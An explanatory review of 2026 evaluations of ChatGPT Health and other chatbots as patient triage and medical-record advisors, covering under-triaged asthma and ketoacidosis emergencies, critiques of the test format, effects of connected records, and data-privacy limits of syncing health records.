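*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) examines how well ChatGPT Health advises patients with new symptoms on whether to stay at home, book an appointment or go to an emergency department. Mount Sinai, whose researchers ran the test, calls it the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health. In January 2026, the researchers gave ChatGPT Health 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender. It had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each version.

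The best-known result is that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 answers), which covered only two conditions. Of those 33 answers, 28 were about a worsening asthma attack and five were about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. In a separate set of more obvious emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta), it recommended the emergency department all 128 times.

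The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. In the version with test results, her breathing capacity had fallen to about 60% of her best. ChatGPT Health often told such patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, partly because they could still speak in full sentences. A patient who followed that advice could stop breathing before the appointment.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, questioned how much of the 52% came from the test itself. The prompt had required a single-letter answer and discouraged clarifying questions. They tested six other models, but not ChatGPT Health, on one version of each case. With the original prompt, the models recommended too little urgency in 17% of answers about the same two conditions. When the models could answer in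 ordinary prose, the figure rose to 50%, but all of those answers recommended care the same day. The scoring counted them as too late because they didn't tell the patient to go to the emergency department immediately.

The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT misses emergencies. The asthma failures are harder to dismiss, because "Go to the ER now" was one of the four choices. The product was also running on a small model, GPT-5 mini, at the time, according to the study log. OpenAI has since replaced it with stronger models.

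Data from real conversations give less reason to assume that newer models solve the problem. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) analyzes 15,555 health conversations from users in four countries. The share of high-risk answers rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in every country, and the smaller "mini" models were riskier than the full-sized ones. Some of the rise may be because people asked newer models harder or more personal questions.

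Chatbots also tend to give advice before they have enough information. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on cases in which a patient reveals symptoms gradually. When the right next step was to ask for more information, the models did so only 33.5% of the time, even when instructed to be brief, safe and action-oriented. When a user wrote only that she felt dizzy, ChatGPT gave home remedies and a long list of reasons to call 911, and asked questions only at the end. A connected record could supply some of the missing facts, such as a new blood pressure drug, but it couldn't show whether one side of her face was drooping.

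### Whether patient data improves the advice

The Mount Sinai researchers did not connect any records, and their prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the message. But they wrote every case twice, once with test results, vital signs and examination findings and once without. This is a rough substitute for a test of connected records. In cases with a single right answer, ChatGPT Health chose it this often:

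| Right level of care | With results | Without results |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 65.6% | 4.7% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 96.9% | 89.1% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 86.2% | 67.5% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 43.8% | 53.1% |

Including test results greatly reduced false alarms. Without them, ChatGPT Health almost always recommended seeing a doctor for harmless problems. But the results did not help overall in the emergencies. For ketoacidosis, it chose the emergency department in all 16 answers without results but in only 11 of 16 with them. In several of the wrong answers, it described normal values, such as the patient's potassium and creatinine, as reassuring. Two emergency conditions are too few to establish a general pattern, but a full record contains many normal results that could mislead a chatbot in the same way.

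Adding results also changed how often ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis message, in ways that make no clinical sense. When a patient described suicidal thoughts and had a method in mind, the message appeared in all 16 versions without results and in none of the 16 with them. In another case involving suicidal thoughts, it appeared more often with results.

Other tests found clear benefits. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) reports that the strongest models identified dangers specific to the patient. For example, GPT-5.5 refused to recommend a beta-blocker, a heart drug that can tighten the airways, to a patient with asthma. Depending on the model, 56% to 99% of answers passed on clinical safety. The most common failure was leaving out the US suicide hotline in a mental health emergency.

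In the most direct comparison, by Sayres and colleagues, clinicians found Gemini's answers more helpful when it had the patient's record. But a longer record also caused more mistakes about time, which automated raters flagged in 5.7% of answers based on full notes and 2.8% of those based on a short summary. Gemini sometimes treated discontinued drugs as current. In another answer, it correctly found that a patient had a history of blood clots and took a combined contraceptive pill, but it did not warn that the pill could be dangerous for her. A doctor would probably recognize the danger, but a patient might assume from the lack of a warning that the pill was safe.

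### Understanding results and finding mistakes

Federal law requires US hospitals to release most test results immediately, so patients often see them before a doctor does. Gulf Today's *An AI assistant can interpret those lab results for you* (2025) cites a survey in which 96% of patients wanted immediate access, even if nobody had reviewed the results. A patient who reads "mild dyslipidemia" on a Friday evening can learn from a chatbot that her cholesterol is slightly high and worry less over the weekend.

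Lin criticizes these tools overall in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, but accepts that they can help with medical jargon, test results and questions for an upcoming visit. An early user said that ChatGPT had turned scattered records into a timeline and into summaries for a physical therapist. OpenAI chose that testimonial for its launch, so it is weak evidence of what most patients experience.

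Some patients also bring the chatbot's opinion to the visit. In the Becker's Hospital Review article *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration*, a doctor named Goldman describes patients who respond to his recommendations by saying they will ask AI. He has also seen patients question recommended vaccines because a chatbot had supported their doubts. A second opinion can also catch a doctor's mistake, but these anecdotes don't show how often chatbots catch mistakes or reinforce doubts about recommended care.

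Patients are well placed to find errors in their own records. In a large US survey from 2020, about one in five who had read their notes reported finding an error. A chatbot can help by putting the notes into plain language, but it is less dependable at finding the errors itself. In Google's study, Gemini sometimes accepted impossible changes in height and weight, and missed examination findings that contradicted the patient's symptoms. If the feverish woman remembers what her penicillin rash was like, she needs to tell her doctor as well as the chatbot.

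### Data that a patient cannot take back

A patient can disconnect her hospital, and OpenAI will then delete the synced records within 30 days. Anything ChatGPT has repeated from them in a conversation remains until she deletes that conversation. Even then, a court order like the one in the New York Times case could require OpenAI to keep the conversation.

OpenAI's partner b.well makes a reasonable case in *With New Tech Comes Curiosity and Questions* that patients who use apps can have more control over their data than HIPAA gives them. For example, HIPAA does not let a patient make a hospital erase her record, whereas she can ask an app to delete its copy. But deletion can't undo a leak or remove a summary she has already sent to someone else. Her record may also describe the illnesses of relatives who had no say in the decision to connect it.

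For many questions, sharing a short summary would probably give the woman most of the benefit. In Google's study, a summary worked about as well as the full notes. To ask about her creatinine, she could type in her last few results with their dates, her age and her current drugs, without sharing the rest of her record.
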